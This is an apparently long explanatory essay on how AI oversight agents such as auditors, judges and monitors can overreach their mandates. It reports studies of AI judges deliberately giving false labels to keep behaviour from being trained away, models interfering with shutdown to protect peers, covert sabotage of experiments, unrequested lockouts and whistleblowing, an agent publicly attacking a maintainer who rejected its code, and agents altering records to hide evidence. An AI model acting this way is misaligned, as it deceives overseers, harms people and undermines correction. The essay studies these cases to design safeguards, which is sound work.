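Most wrong verdicts are simple mistakes. *PReMISE* (2026) gives the example of a judge instructed to reward answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear". It may give a high score to a fluent answer that promises a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30. The instruction is vague, but it doesn't leave the judge to choose between values; the judge just fails to detect that the answer is false.

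One way to look for an aim is to give the auditor the same invoice many times. Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. Suppose a payment is correct, and each wrong hold counts as 1 and each release as 0. If the auditor holds the payment in 3 of 30 runs, its error is 0.1, of which variance makes up 0.09, or 90%, so its mistakes are mostly erratic. If it holds the payment in 27 of 30 runs, the error is 0.9 and variance makes up only 10%, because it gets this payment wrong consistently.

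An auditor can make the same mistake repeatedly without having an aim. It may, for example, misread a smudged 300 as 800 every time. But such misreadings should depend on the quality of the documents, whereas an aim should favour one outcome across unrelated documents. To investigate suspicious holds at the end of the month, the company could rerun the same invoices with mid-month dates. If the holds vanish, the date influenced them, but the test wouldn't show whether that influence came from an old memo, a badly chosen reward or something the model learned years ago.

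*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a monitor calibrated last quarter may now send different cases to people, even though it looks the same to its users. It adds that AI agents acting as judges can drift further, because their decisions depend on longer sequences of observations and actions. If the number of holds rises after the vendor updates its model, drift is the first explanation to rule out.

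### Aren't today's auditors too simple for this?

Many oversight agents in use now are classifiers, like the one that approves commands in Claude Code. A model receives a proposed action with some context, returns a verdict and stops. It doesn't remember earlier cases and can't carry out a plan, so worrying about its aims seems odd.

This objection is a good answer to the fear that an auditor will gather access or resist being switched off, because a program that runs for a few seconds and can only return a score can't do either. It also answers the more dramatic version of the worry about learned goals, in which an auditor pursues a hidden aim for many months.

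Removing an auditor's memory between cases doesn't help if its mandate is vague. The models that applied the banned majority rule were judging each case in isolation, and a bias repeated over thousands of separate verdicts has the same effect as a plan. The reward rule *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*) also describes a single decision and requires no memory. A classifier without memory can still learn in training to treat new suppliers as suspect, and a misleading text can redirect it for as long as the text stays among the documents it reads.

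The indirect route may even be worse with a simple auditor, because the payment agent or its developers do the learning. They can predict a classifier that treats similar payments alike more easily than one that assesses each case separately.

The objection will also apply to fewer systems if auditors become more elaborate. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes audit agents that continuously monitor the primary agent, keep a running estimate of whether it is acting as intended, and can trigger temporary limits on its privileges. Both this design and the procurement monitor that looks for patterns over a quarter are only proposals, but they address a weakness of short-lived classifiers. If the invoice company restarted its auditor for every payment, the auditor could not develop an aim over time, but it would also miss a supplier that delivers slightly less than ordered each time.

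## What overstepping by AI overseers has been observed?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a monitor or audit agent in live use that pursued an aim its operator hadn't set. The nearest evidence comes from experiments, from one AI manager in a real shop, and from agents that had other jobs. Few of these cases involve a dedicated overseer outside a simulation:

| Case | Was it an overseer? | Setting | Did its instructions invite boldness? |
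|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that entered government websites or acted on their own in bank accounts | No | Live | Apparently not |
| An AI manager in charge of a shopkeeping agent | Yes, though a manager and not an auditor | Live | Apparently not |
| AI judges and auditors that gave false labels | Yes | Simulated | No, but they were told how the labels would be used |
| Models that protected other models | In some tasks, as evaluators | Simulated | No |
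| Claude Opus 4 locking out users or contacting the authorities | No | Simulated | Yes, in the most extreme cases |
| Models that found wrongdoing in fictional organisations | Sometimes | Simulated | Yes, they were told to act autonomously |
| An assistant that tried to expose a fictional AI company | No | Simulated | To some extent |

### Live incidents

The live incidents of 2026 mostly involved agents doing ordinary work or taking a test. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* reports that since 23 September OpenAI has disclosed that its agents accessed Australian and US government websites without authorisation. OpenAI is still working out how far the breaches went, at a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day. According to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), leading US banks have found unapproved AI agents inside customer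 accounts, sometimes acting independently of the customer's instructions. A senior bank official said that banks have difficulty distinguishing customer-authorised agents from those that have gone rogue.

In another live case, an autonomous agent targeted the person overseeing its work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected the agent's code change. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

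Some entries in incident databases, such as the OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), record laboratory studies rather than live events. Counting these entries would overstate how often AI systems have overstepped in real use.

The lack of live cases is only weak evidence that oversight agents stay within their mandates. Companies have not used these agents for long and have little reason to publish their failures. Overreach can also look like normal work. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss an agent that uses an authorised tool for an unintended purpose. An AI auditor that held month-end invoices to improve the company's cash balance would be an example, and probably nobody would be monitoring it.

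### An AI manager in a real shop

The best-documented live case of one AI agent supervising another comes from a shop in Anthropic's offices. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius, an agent based on Claude, sold real goods there and at first lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added another AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. In one message, Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval, which made Cash something like a monitor with the power to hold transactions.

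Anthropic introduced Cash, the shop's chief executive, partly to stop Claudius from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price of an item. Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite Cash's management.

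A company that tracked only discounts would have thought the supervisor was working well. The switch to refunds could be read as Cash pursuing a goal it hadn't been given, keeping customers happy at the shop's expense. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which would fit that reading. But the published figures don't show whether Cash consistently favoured customers or just judged each request badly. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

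Cash once accused itself of overreach. An engineer asked the shop to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions in January, and Cash drew up a contract under which one side would later pay the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price. Another employee pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans onion futures. Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for its "initial overreach". Agreeing prices was part of Cash's job, and the contract would arguably have been proper if it had been legal. By the definition used here, it was probably a mistake rather than overreach, so an agent's own description of its conduct isn't a reliable guide to what went wrong.

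The two agents also sometimes chatted all night, drifting from sales to "eternal transcendence". Nobody had asked for this, but it looks more like a habit than a goal they were pursuing. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern when it let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely. It later curbed the problem in the shop with firmer instructions.

Cash's main fault was therefore too little control over the agent it supervised. A simple procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer helped more than Cash, the chief executive, did. The evidence comes from a single shop that ran on models that are now old (Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5) and had customers who enjoyed tricking it. Still, it is a reason to worry about lenient overseers as well as overzealous ones.

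### Judges that change the verdict

Lynch and colleagues found the clearest case of a dedicated overseer pursuing a goal nobody gave it. An AI judge sometimes gave false labels to transcripts in which a Claude model had refused to carry out an experiment. The researchers noticed this and designed a test to find out why.

The judge read a transcript in which an agent refused an instruction, and had to label the agent as compliant or non-compliant with its operator. There were 18 transcripts. In ten of them, the agent objected to experiments meant to distress AI systems, and in the other eight it objected to the surveillance of citizens. The correct label was always "non-compliant", however good the agent's reasons. In one version, the judge's instructions added that non-compliant transcripts would become negative examples in training, which would make future models less likely to refuse. Another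 version left out that sentence. Each judge gave 90 answers per version, and the Claude judges gave the wrong label this often:

| Judge | Told that the label would train refusals away | Told of no consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% |

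The errors in the right-hand column seem to come mostly from a vague question. For instance, some judges reasoned that an agent refusing a harmful request was complying with a higher-level instruction. But adding one sentence about consequences raised the error rate by 40 to 58 percentage points. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the sentence, so that "compliant" transcripts would become the negative examples, the error rate fell to 3.3% for Opus 4.8 and 16.7% for Mythos Preview.

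The transcripts and the correct answers had not changed, so misreading can't explain the difference. Some judges also acknowledged that the agent had refused, but said they chose the other label because they expected the correct one to train away behaviour they considered right.

A stricter definition of the two labels sharply cut the Claude judges' error rates, to between 6.7% and 23.3%, even when their instructions mentioned the training. Opus 4.8 then gave the correct label 92.2% of the time, but 75.6% of Mythos Preview's answers contained no valid label, mostly because it declined to give one. Explicitly allowing the Claude judges to decline the original, looser question worked less well. They usually declined, but they still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases and never gave the right one.

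The effect also appeared in an agent that had carried out a whole audit. The researchers asked Petri's auditor to finish each audit with a report and a label, and told it that models labelled non-compliant would be retrained. Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. With the consequence reversed, none of the 30 runs produced a wrong label. In one of the Opus 4.6 runs, the report accurately described the refusal and then labelled the agent compliant. A person reading that report would probably notice the contradiction, but it would be missed by software that collected only the labels.

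Judges from other developers were wrong 1.1% to 14.4% of the time in the main test. This doesn't show that they are more reliable in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to see as morally important and did not search as hard for issues that might sway other models. The prompt also stated the consequence. An operator could leave that out, although an auditor may still guess what its findings are for.

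### Models that protect other models

Judges that skew their verdicts to preserve a kind of behaviour resemble models that protect a particular AI system. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the protective acts seen across eight models went well beyond lenient grading and included interfering with shutdown and pretending to comply. The models were more protective of systems that had been cooperative in the past, with rates of up to 99%, but they also protected uncooperative ones. That figure is the highest rate in any condition, so it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary evaluator would protect another system.

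Lynch and colleagues tested a research agent that had objected to an experiment because it might remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while the other 11 models acted covertly in only one of 220 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model, so it may not behave the same way in real work.

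None of these agents was an overseer. The researchers worry that a judge reviewing such a run might share the agent's objection and not report the sabotage. They have seen each half of this failure separately but have not shown both happening together.

### Reports that nobody asked for

AI models reporting their users to outsiders drew attention in May 2025, when Anthropic published the system card, a long safety report, for Claude Opus 4. A passage of the card quoted by Willison describes tests in which users were doing something egregiously wrong, the model could run commands on a computer, and its instructions included a phrase like "take initiative". Under these conditions, the model frequently locked users out of systems or sent bulk emails to the press and law enforcement. VentureBeat reported the reaction under the title *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior*.

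Anthropic searched 414 transcripts of automated tests for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested, including but not limited to reporting wrongdoing. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4, or 14%, compared with between 36 and 45 for three other Claude models. Anthropic considered the behaviour somewhat stronger in Opus 4 but not new, and saw it as part of a general increase in initiative. The same tendency led the model to tidy up a whole piece of code when someone had asked for one change.

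Later that year, Anthropic used Petri to study what makes models report wrongdoing. It hid evidence of wrongdoing in a fictional organisation's files and gave a model a routine job, such as summarising documents for a meeting. Some of the models were meant to act as autonomous monitoring systems, a role closer to that of an oversight agent, although they monitored people rather than other AI systems.

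Models that worked alone towards a goal that conflicted with the wrongdoing were much more likely to act on it than models that reported to a user, which usually just told the user. Models tended to raise the matter internally unless the organisation's leaders were involved. Suggestive remarks, such as a warning that the regulator must not find out, measurably affected only two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1.

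Most worryingly, some models tried to report organisations that had done nothing wrong. In one test, a company was releasing clean water into the ocean, and the files said this was safe but also contained messages about keeping it "under wraps". Some models still tried to report the company, though less often than when there was real wrongdoing. Anthropic suspects that they were partly following the conventions of fiction, where a secret is expected to be significant.

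In a test by Lynch and colleagues, newer models rarely sent confidential material outside the company, even though the evidence of wrongdoing was strong. An AI assistant at a fictional version of an AI company found that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Its instructions were to do the right thing "even when it's hard". Managers dismissed the concern, an employee resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared folder. Across 13 models with 20 runs each, the model itself disclosed confidential information in nine of 260 runs. Opus 4.7 did so three times, and Opus 4.8 never did.

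That count leaves out indirect disclosure. In an earlier transcript, after the company's systems blocked an email from Claude Opus 4.5 to outside auditors, the model instead gave the evidence to a nervous junior researcher. It kept her informed of developments and helped her word a question about the result, which she posted in a chat channel shared with safety researchers at other organisations. It also warned her about the risks and told her she did not have to act. Lynch and colleagues could not find a reliable way to count this kind of coaching automatically.

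*Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* (2026) tested agents that process confidential documents in regulated industries, a job much like an auditor's. In 128 scenarios across 16 fields, the open-source models overrode their instructions up to 47.7% of the time. That figure covers leaking data and tampering with evidence as well as reporting to outsiders. Suppressing a model's trained tendency to refuse requests, a modification called "abliteration", made external reporting less common, so safety training seems to be part of the reason a model reports on the organisation using it.

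Agents can also report too little, even to the person they work for, and what they report depends heavily on what that person has asked for. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave four models simple tasks, such as checking a reservation, on a message board where one AI account had left instructions for another. When the message was harmful and in plain text, the models told their user that it was meant for another AI in 16 of 128 sessions. After the researchers added a sentence asking to hear about such messages, the models did so in 127 of 128. For encoded messages, the gain was smaller, at 53 to 55 percentage points, partly because some models could not decode them.

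### A safeguard, or an unaccountable act?

Advocates of AI whistleblowing start from what AI systems can see. The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* points out that AI monitors can read the logs of both human users and other AI systems. In one example, an agent discovers that its own user has turned off alerts for unauthorised access and set up an unexplained route for sending data out of the company. The agent reports this through the company's internal whistleblowing channel without telling the user, who might otherwise destroy the evidence. The argument matters most when the operator itself is criminal, because a monitor that reports only to that operator can't protect anyone else.

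The opposing view is that an AI system usually knows too little to accuse anyone. Anthropic says whistleblowing by AI systems could in principle prevent some serious harm, but is not generally appropriate for current systems because they often see limited or skewed information and misunderstand it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, forbids models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent, directs models towards cautious steps such as raising concerns or declining to continue.

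Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*, written for corporate compliance officers, asks what they would do with a report from an AI agent. An officer can interview an employee who makes an accusation, protect her from retaliation and discipline her if she made it up. None of this works in the same way for a model, and the company that built the model may not want to answer for its report. Slavkovik and van der Torre (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that machine whistleblowing should follow principles rooted in society's existing understanding of whistleblowing. They want governments to decide what machines may report and how the law should protect developers of whistleblowing machines.

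The experiments so far favour the cautious view, because these models don't act consistently enough to be a safeguard. In another of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, a startup founder tried to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 altered the company's records in ways that could hide evidence against him, but in another run it used his laptop to warn the investors. False accusations are also a problem. If an auditor with the 16.5% precision of the earlier example reported every supplier it flagged, the police would receive about five reports on innocent suppliers for each report on a guilty one.

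The safeguard is also least dependable against the people it is meant to catch. A criminal can modify an open-weight model or rent a more compliant one. DeepSeek V4 altered the founder's records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Unrequested reporting might still catch criminals who hadn't thought about which model to use, but it would also expose honest operators to false reports.

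The remaining case is an overseer that has good evidence against its own operator. Suppose the invoice company's finance director tells the auditor to stop flagging a supplier whose deliveries are always short. She may be taking a share of the money, or she may have arranged a refund that isn't in the auditor's records. The auditor can't tell which from the invoices. It can decline to mark the payments as correct and record why, without accusing anyone. The evidence is then available to anyone who later has the authority to investigate.

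## How can an oversight agent be held to its mandate?

The finance director's order to stop flagging a supplier would be easier to judge if the company had written down who may change the auditor's instructions. Without a written mandate, it is hard to tell whether an auditor has overreached, though a mandate can't prevent overreach. The other safeguards either enforce the mandate or help people notice when the auditor goes beyond it.

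### A sample mandate

The invoice company could give its auditor a mandate like this one, valid from 1 January to 30 June:

1. The auditor checks that the company pays only for goods it ordered and received. It has no other purpose, and managing cash is not part of its job.
2. It may read orders, invoices, warehouse receipts, suppliers' bank details and the payment agent's trace. It may not read staff mail.
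3. It may hold the disputed part of a payment if it cites the rule that the payment seems to break. A clerk decides within two working days. It may refuse a payment outright only if the supplier's bank account changed in the past 30 days.
4. After 20 holds in one day it may only send alerts, until a clerk has reviewed the holds.
5. If no rule fits, or if it needs other records, it asks the accounts manager. No answer means no.
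6. A separate program logs everything the auditor reads, holds, refuses or asks for.
7. A supplier can appeal to a clerk who had no part in the decision and who starts from the original documents.
8. Nobody may train the payment agent on a verdict until someone in accounts has approved it.
9. Only the finance director and the head of internal audit, acting together, may change this mandate. The auditor's login expires on 30 June.

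Under clause 9, the finance director alone can't tell the auditor to ignore a supplier. The mandate's end date limits overreach in scope and power by ending permissions that nobody remembers to withdraw. If the accounts department gives the auditor access to staff mail for one investigation, that access ends in June at the latest. The weak point is renewal, since a busy manager may extend the whole mandate every six months without reading it.

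Recording which version of the mandate applied to each decision also helps. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system whose logs include a hash of the permissions and rules in force when each decision was made, so that an outsider can reconstruct it. A supplier who appeals in July against a hold imposed in June can then base the appeal on the rules that applied in June.

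### Limits outside the model

An instruction in the auditor's prompt is a weak limit. Akidau et al. (2026), in *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*, point out that an unpredictable agent may ignore such an instruction and a capable one may get around it. If nothing else enforces the limit, nothing stops the agent when that happens. Akidau et al. are describing their own company's product, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

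The auditor should therefore have its own login, which opens only the records in clause 2. This limits overreach in scope. *Guardian Agent Metagovernance (Guards for the Guardians)*, an unsigned wiki page that draws on Gartner's market guide, warns against letting an oversight agent log in as the user it supervises, because nobody could tell from the log which of them had acted. However, access limits are often too coarse. For example, a login that opens the receipts folder also opens anything staff have saved there by mistake.

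Fixed rules in the payment software can limit the auditor's power. For example, the software can count holds and reject the twenty-first, whatever reason the auditor gives. The wiki page also recommends a dry run, in which the software records the auditor's decisions without carrying them out. The company could read a month of these records before letting the auditor refuse real payments.

A rule enforces only what somebody programmed, and it may not suit the circumstances. The limit of 20 holds would contain a faulty auditor, but it would also block necessary holds during a real wave of fraud. Someone also has to check that the rules are running. Ghanem and Al-Bander want audits to record the configuration in force at run time, because a software package can silently load a reduced set of rules under its usual name and version. Access limits and caps on holds also can't distinguish a payment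 held to catch an overcharge from one held to improve the month-end cash balance.

### One component detects and another decides

The auditor's power shrinks further if it can't carry out its own verdicts. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) divides the work of an agent with administrator rights among four components. One plans an action, a policy gate allows or blocks it, a third carries it out and an independent auditor reviews the log. The agent can't alter the gate, its rules, the log or the auditor. Each approval applies to the exact text of one command and works only once. If a person doesn't answer a request for approval, the system treats the silence as a refusal but doesn't attribute it to anyone.

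The same division would suit the invoice auditor. It would submit a finding that lists the invoice, the rule and the amount. A small program would then check that the rule exists and that the hold is within the limits before placing the hold. The auditor would have no means of cancelling an order.

But such a program checks only the form of a finding, and the clerk must decide whether it is true. Treating silence as a refusal also works better for some requests than for others. An unanswered request to read staff mail does the staff no harm, but an unanswered request for a clerk to decide on a hold leaves the supplier unpaid, so clause 3 sets a deadline.

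### A disputed hold

Suppose a supplier bills $4,000 for 400 valves at $10 each, but the warehouse counted only 300 on delivery. The auditor holds the whole $4,000 and cites the rule against paying for goods that did not arrive. It also asks the accounts manager for permission to search the site manager's mailbox, in case the missing valves went straight to a building site. The accounts manager doesn't answer, so the auditor doesn't search the mailbox.

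The supplier appeals and sends a delivery note for 100 valves with a foreman's signature. A second clerk confirms the delivery with the foreman by phone and releases the payment the next day.

Holding $1,000 was an honest error, since clause 3 would have allowed it if 100 valves had been missing. Holding the other $3,000 was overreach. That money was never in dispute, so the hold on it would have been improper even if the auditor had been right about the valves. The auditor acted properly in asking for access to the mailbox instead of looking without permission.

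The auditor could not hold just $1,000 because the payment software can only hold whole invoices. Under clause 5, the auditor should have asked the accounts manager what to do. The company can change the software or the mandate, and it may want to add site delivery notes to the records in clause 2.

People need a log of an oversight agent's decisions to detect overreach. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes an overseeing agent that records every decision in exactly one log entry, including which rule a rejected proposal would have broken. Entries can't be removed. In the paper's basic design, only the overseer writes to the log. An auditor built on a language model shouldn't write its own log, since Akidau et al. warn that a compromised agent that reports its own actions can omit or alter them. Even a complete log only helps people find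 overreach afterwards, and someone has to read it.

Appeals correct overreach in power if the person affected knows about the decision and the company can reverse it, but nobody can reverse the reading of a private message. Appeals also reveal only some of the auditor's errors, because suppliers complain when it wrongly holds a payment but not when it lets an inflated bill through. A company that adjusted its auditor only in response to appeals would gradually make it too lenient.

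### Before a verdict becomes training data

The company's records now contain a correct payment that the auditor flagged by mistake. If the company trained its payment agent on all flagged payments, the agent might learn to avoid site deliveries. Clause 8 requires a person to confirm the auditor's verdict before the company trains on it. Of all the clauses, this one most directly addresses the danger that an auditor will give the primary agent an objective nobody chose.

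Checking verdicts one at a time isn't quite enough, because an agent trained on correct verdicts can still learn the wrong lesson. Suppose foreign suppliers send 15% of the invoices but account for 60% of the confirmed flags, because the auditor checks them more often. An agent trained on those flags may learn to suspect foreign suppliers in general. The person who approves the training set should compare it with the company's payments as a whole.

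The company should also not tell the auditor how its verdicts will be used, because the Claude judges described earlier gave far more false labels when told that the labels would train a model to stop refusing.

### Tests with planted invoices

The company can also plant test invoices among the real ones, as long as the payment software stops them from reaching the bank. Some should be bad, such as a duplicate bill with new bank details, and others should look odd but be correct, like the site delivery. A few could tempt the auditor to overreach, for instance with a note that the explanation is in the purchasing manager's mailbox.

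The company needs both good and bad cases to test the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander would have auditors report their detection rate and false-flag rate together or not at all. Suppose the company plants 50 bad invoices and 50 good ones, and the auditor holds 45 of the bad ones and five of the good ones. Its measured detection rate is 90% and its measured false-flag rate is 10%. But with so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%, and the true false-flag rate from 3% to 22%.

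Planted cases can reveal when an auditor exceeds its scope or powers. They are less effective at revealing a hidden purpose, because the company has to guess the purpose before it can design a case to expose it. They also test only the temptations their designers thought of, and an auditor that recognises a planted case may behave better than usual.

### Who audits the auditor?

The person or program running any of these safeguards could also fail or overreach. Adding another auditor to check their work would leave the new auditor unwatched. The new auditor would also need access to records and some power to overrule the one below it, so it could overreach too. If both auditors run on similar models, they will probably miss many of the same things.

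The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards themselves. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) agreed that an endless series of guards is logically possible but denied that enforcement always needs one. He gave several ways the series can end.

One way to hold an oversight agent to its mandate is to use a mechanical device, such as the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The spikes work without relying on a guard's honesty. The auditor's restricted login and its limit of 20 holds work in much the same way, although someone still has to maintain them.

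The series can also end with people. Hurwicz used the word "intervenors" for guardians whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have the power to discourage it in others. He thought such people existed, though they might be rare. Even without them, voters who suffer from corruption can throw out an official who tolerates it in subordinates. At the invoice company, the suppliers harmed by wrongful holds can't switch off the auditor, and the managers who can may never notice the holds. If a supplier's appeal reaches a manager, someone with the power to act learns of the harm.

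Hurwicz also described a circle of three guards. The first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third. This works if being watched is enough to make a guard behave. Three AI auditors could form such a circle, but one misleading document might fool them all, and some models have shielded other AI systems in experiments. Disagreement within the circle would still be useful, and the wiki page on guardian agents recommends investigating disagreements between two such agents.

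Hurwicz's most useful example for AI auditors may be a sting operation. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials set a trap, which led to arrests. Hurwicz thought it reasonable to believe that these officials acted out of self-interest, since the operation advanced their careers. A planted invoice can test an AI auditor in the same way, and whoever plants it can also be acting out of self-interest.

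The wiki page ends the chain of overseers with a small one of very narrow scope, which people audit on a fixed schedule. That seems sensible if people have time for the audits. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems with many agents. The people at the end of the chain therefore need a task small enough to do properly.

### What a sample of 300 decisions can show

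A random sample makes the task manageable. Let *p* be the share of the auditor's decisions that overreach, *s* the chance that a reviewer recognises overreach when she sees it, and *n* the number of decisions she reviews. The chance of finding at least one case is:

1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

If 1% of decisions overreach and the reviewer recognises every case, 300 decisions give a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At ten minutes each, the review takes 50 hours. The result gets worse quickly if overreach is rarer or harder to recognise:

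| Share of decisions that overreach | Reviewer recognises every case | Reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% |

A reviewer who finds no overreach in 300 decisions can be fairly confident that the rate of overreach is below about 1%, if she would have recognised a case. But an auditor that makes 10,000 decisions a month could still overreach almost 100 times in that month. Spreading the review over a year, at 25 decisions a month, makes it easier to fit in, but if the rate is 1%, the reviewer has only a 22% chance of finding a case in any given month.

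The company is more likely to catch overreach if it samples the auditor's uses of its power. Suppose the 10,000 decisions include 500 holds, and all 100 cases of overreach are among them. One hold in five is then improper, and a review of 14 random holds has a 96% chance of finding at least one improper hold. But reviewing only holds would never reveal a search of somebody's mailbox, so the reviewer also needs a sample of what the auditor reads.

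Neither sample is much use against a hidden purpose, which shows only in the pattern of many decisions.

### A guard without goals

Some researchers hope to build a guard that has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. The surrounding software would block the action if the risk were too high. The paper says more research is needed to establish whether such a guard would guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals.

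*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the design, which centres on a Predictor that assigns probabilities to statements about the world. Two features are meant to stop the Predictor from acquiring goals.

The training data distinguish facts from claims. A supplier's note that reads "the finance director has approved this payment" would enter the data as the fact that the supplier made this claim. The Predictor separately estimates the probability that the director approved the payment. It would learn to explain why people wrote a text, whereas ordinary language models learn to continue human text and pick up the goals expressed in it.

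Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, a property Bengio and colleagues call "consequence-invariance". Rewarding the invoice auditor whenever a clerk upholds its flags would violate this property, because the auditor could then get more reward by persuading the clerk. The Predictor may forecast that a clerk will release a payment, but training doesn't reward it if she does.

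The guard is a simple rule in ordinary software. An operator defines a harmful event, *H*, and the Predictor estimates the probability of *H* if the system takes an action and if it doesn't. The guard converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and blocks the action if taking it raises the log-odds by at least a threshold *α*. Suppose the chance of a large fraud is 0.1% if a company withholds a payment and 2% if it pays. Paying raises the log-odds from −6.9 to −3.9, a difference of 3.0, so a guard with *α* = 2 would block the payment. If paying raised the chance only to 0.5%, the difference would be 1.6 and the guard would allow it.

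The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk of *H* even behind the guard:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with a similar error score, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

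The argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guard for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. That caution is needed because one blind spot about manipulation could cause thousands of the errors at once. They also argue that *C* should be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. Neither quantity can be computed in practice.

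The argument has other gaps, most of which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They specify what the separation of facts from claims must achieve, but don't give a finished method for achieving it. They leave out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from a lack of data, hostile queries and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. The rule also assumes that holding back is the safe choice, but withholding a payment isn't always safe. Many actions that each pass the threshold could together do serious harm, as a long run of slightly inflated invoices would.

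*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, a 2025 paper, makes the more basic objection that a Scientist AI filtering prompts for a more powerful agent can't reliably block every harmful one. Bengio seems to accept that a weak guard is inadequate. He told The Guardian that the guard must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. But the paper also questions the point of using the untrusted agent if the guard is equally capable and costs about as much to run.

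One answer is that a Predictor only estimates probabilities, while the company needs something that pays invoices. Software could turn the Predictor's estimates into actions so that it paid invoices too, but the 2026 safety argument doesn't cover such an agent. Even if the first part of the objection is right, a guard could be useful, since a filter that misses some harmful prompts may still stop most of them.

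For now the guard is mainly a plan. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop the system, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) quotes one of its directors calling the system "the ideal solution" for monitoring advanced AI. The same announcement describes the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, and the experiments to test those assumptions are still proposals. Canada and Germany are providing C$300 million for the next phase, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction.

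Even a successful Scientist AI would replace only some of the safeguards. The Predictor's lack of goals would protect against overreach in purpose, but it would still need access to records, and the software around it would still need the power to block. If the invoice company defined *H* as "a supplier receives money before the end of the month", an honest Predictor would help it delay every payment. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Predictor as one of several layers, alongside partly independent controls.

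## Who appoints the auditor, and who answers for its decisions?

The finance director and the head of internal audit can change the invoice company's mandate, so nothing in it stops them if they agree to ignore a supplier. An outside auditor could object, but someone has to give that auditor access, agree on what it may publish and have the power to dismiss it. Companies that build AI models have the same problem on a larger scale, and in 2026 several of them negotiated terms with outside auditors.

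### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who controls access? | Who controls publication? | Who can dismiss the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer audits itself | The developer | The developer | The developer, as employer |
| The developer pays an outside firm | The developer, within the contract | Depends on the contract | The developer, by not renewing the contract |
| The developer admits an unpaid outside body | The developer, by invitation | The outside body, subject to the developer's redactions | The developer, by not inviting it back |
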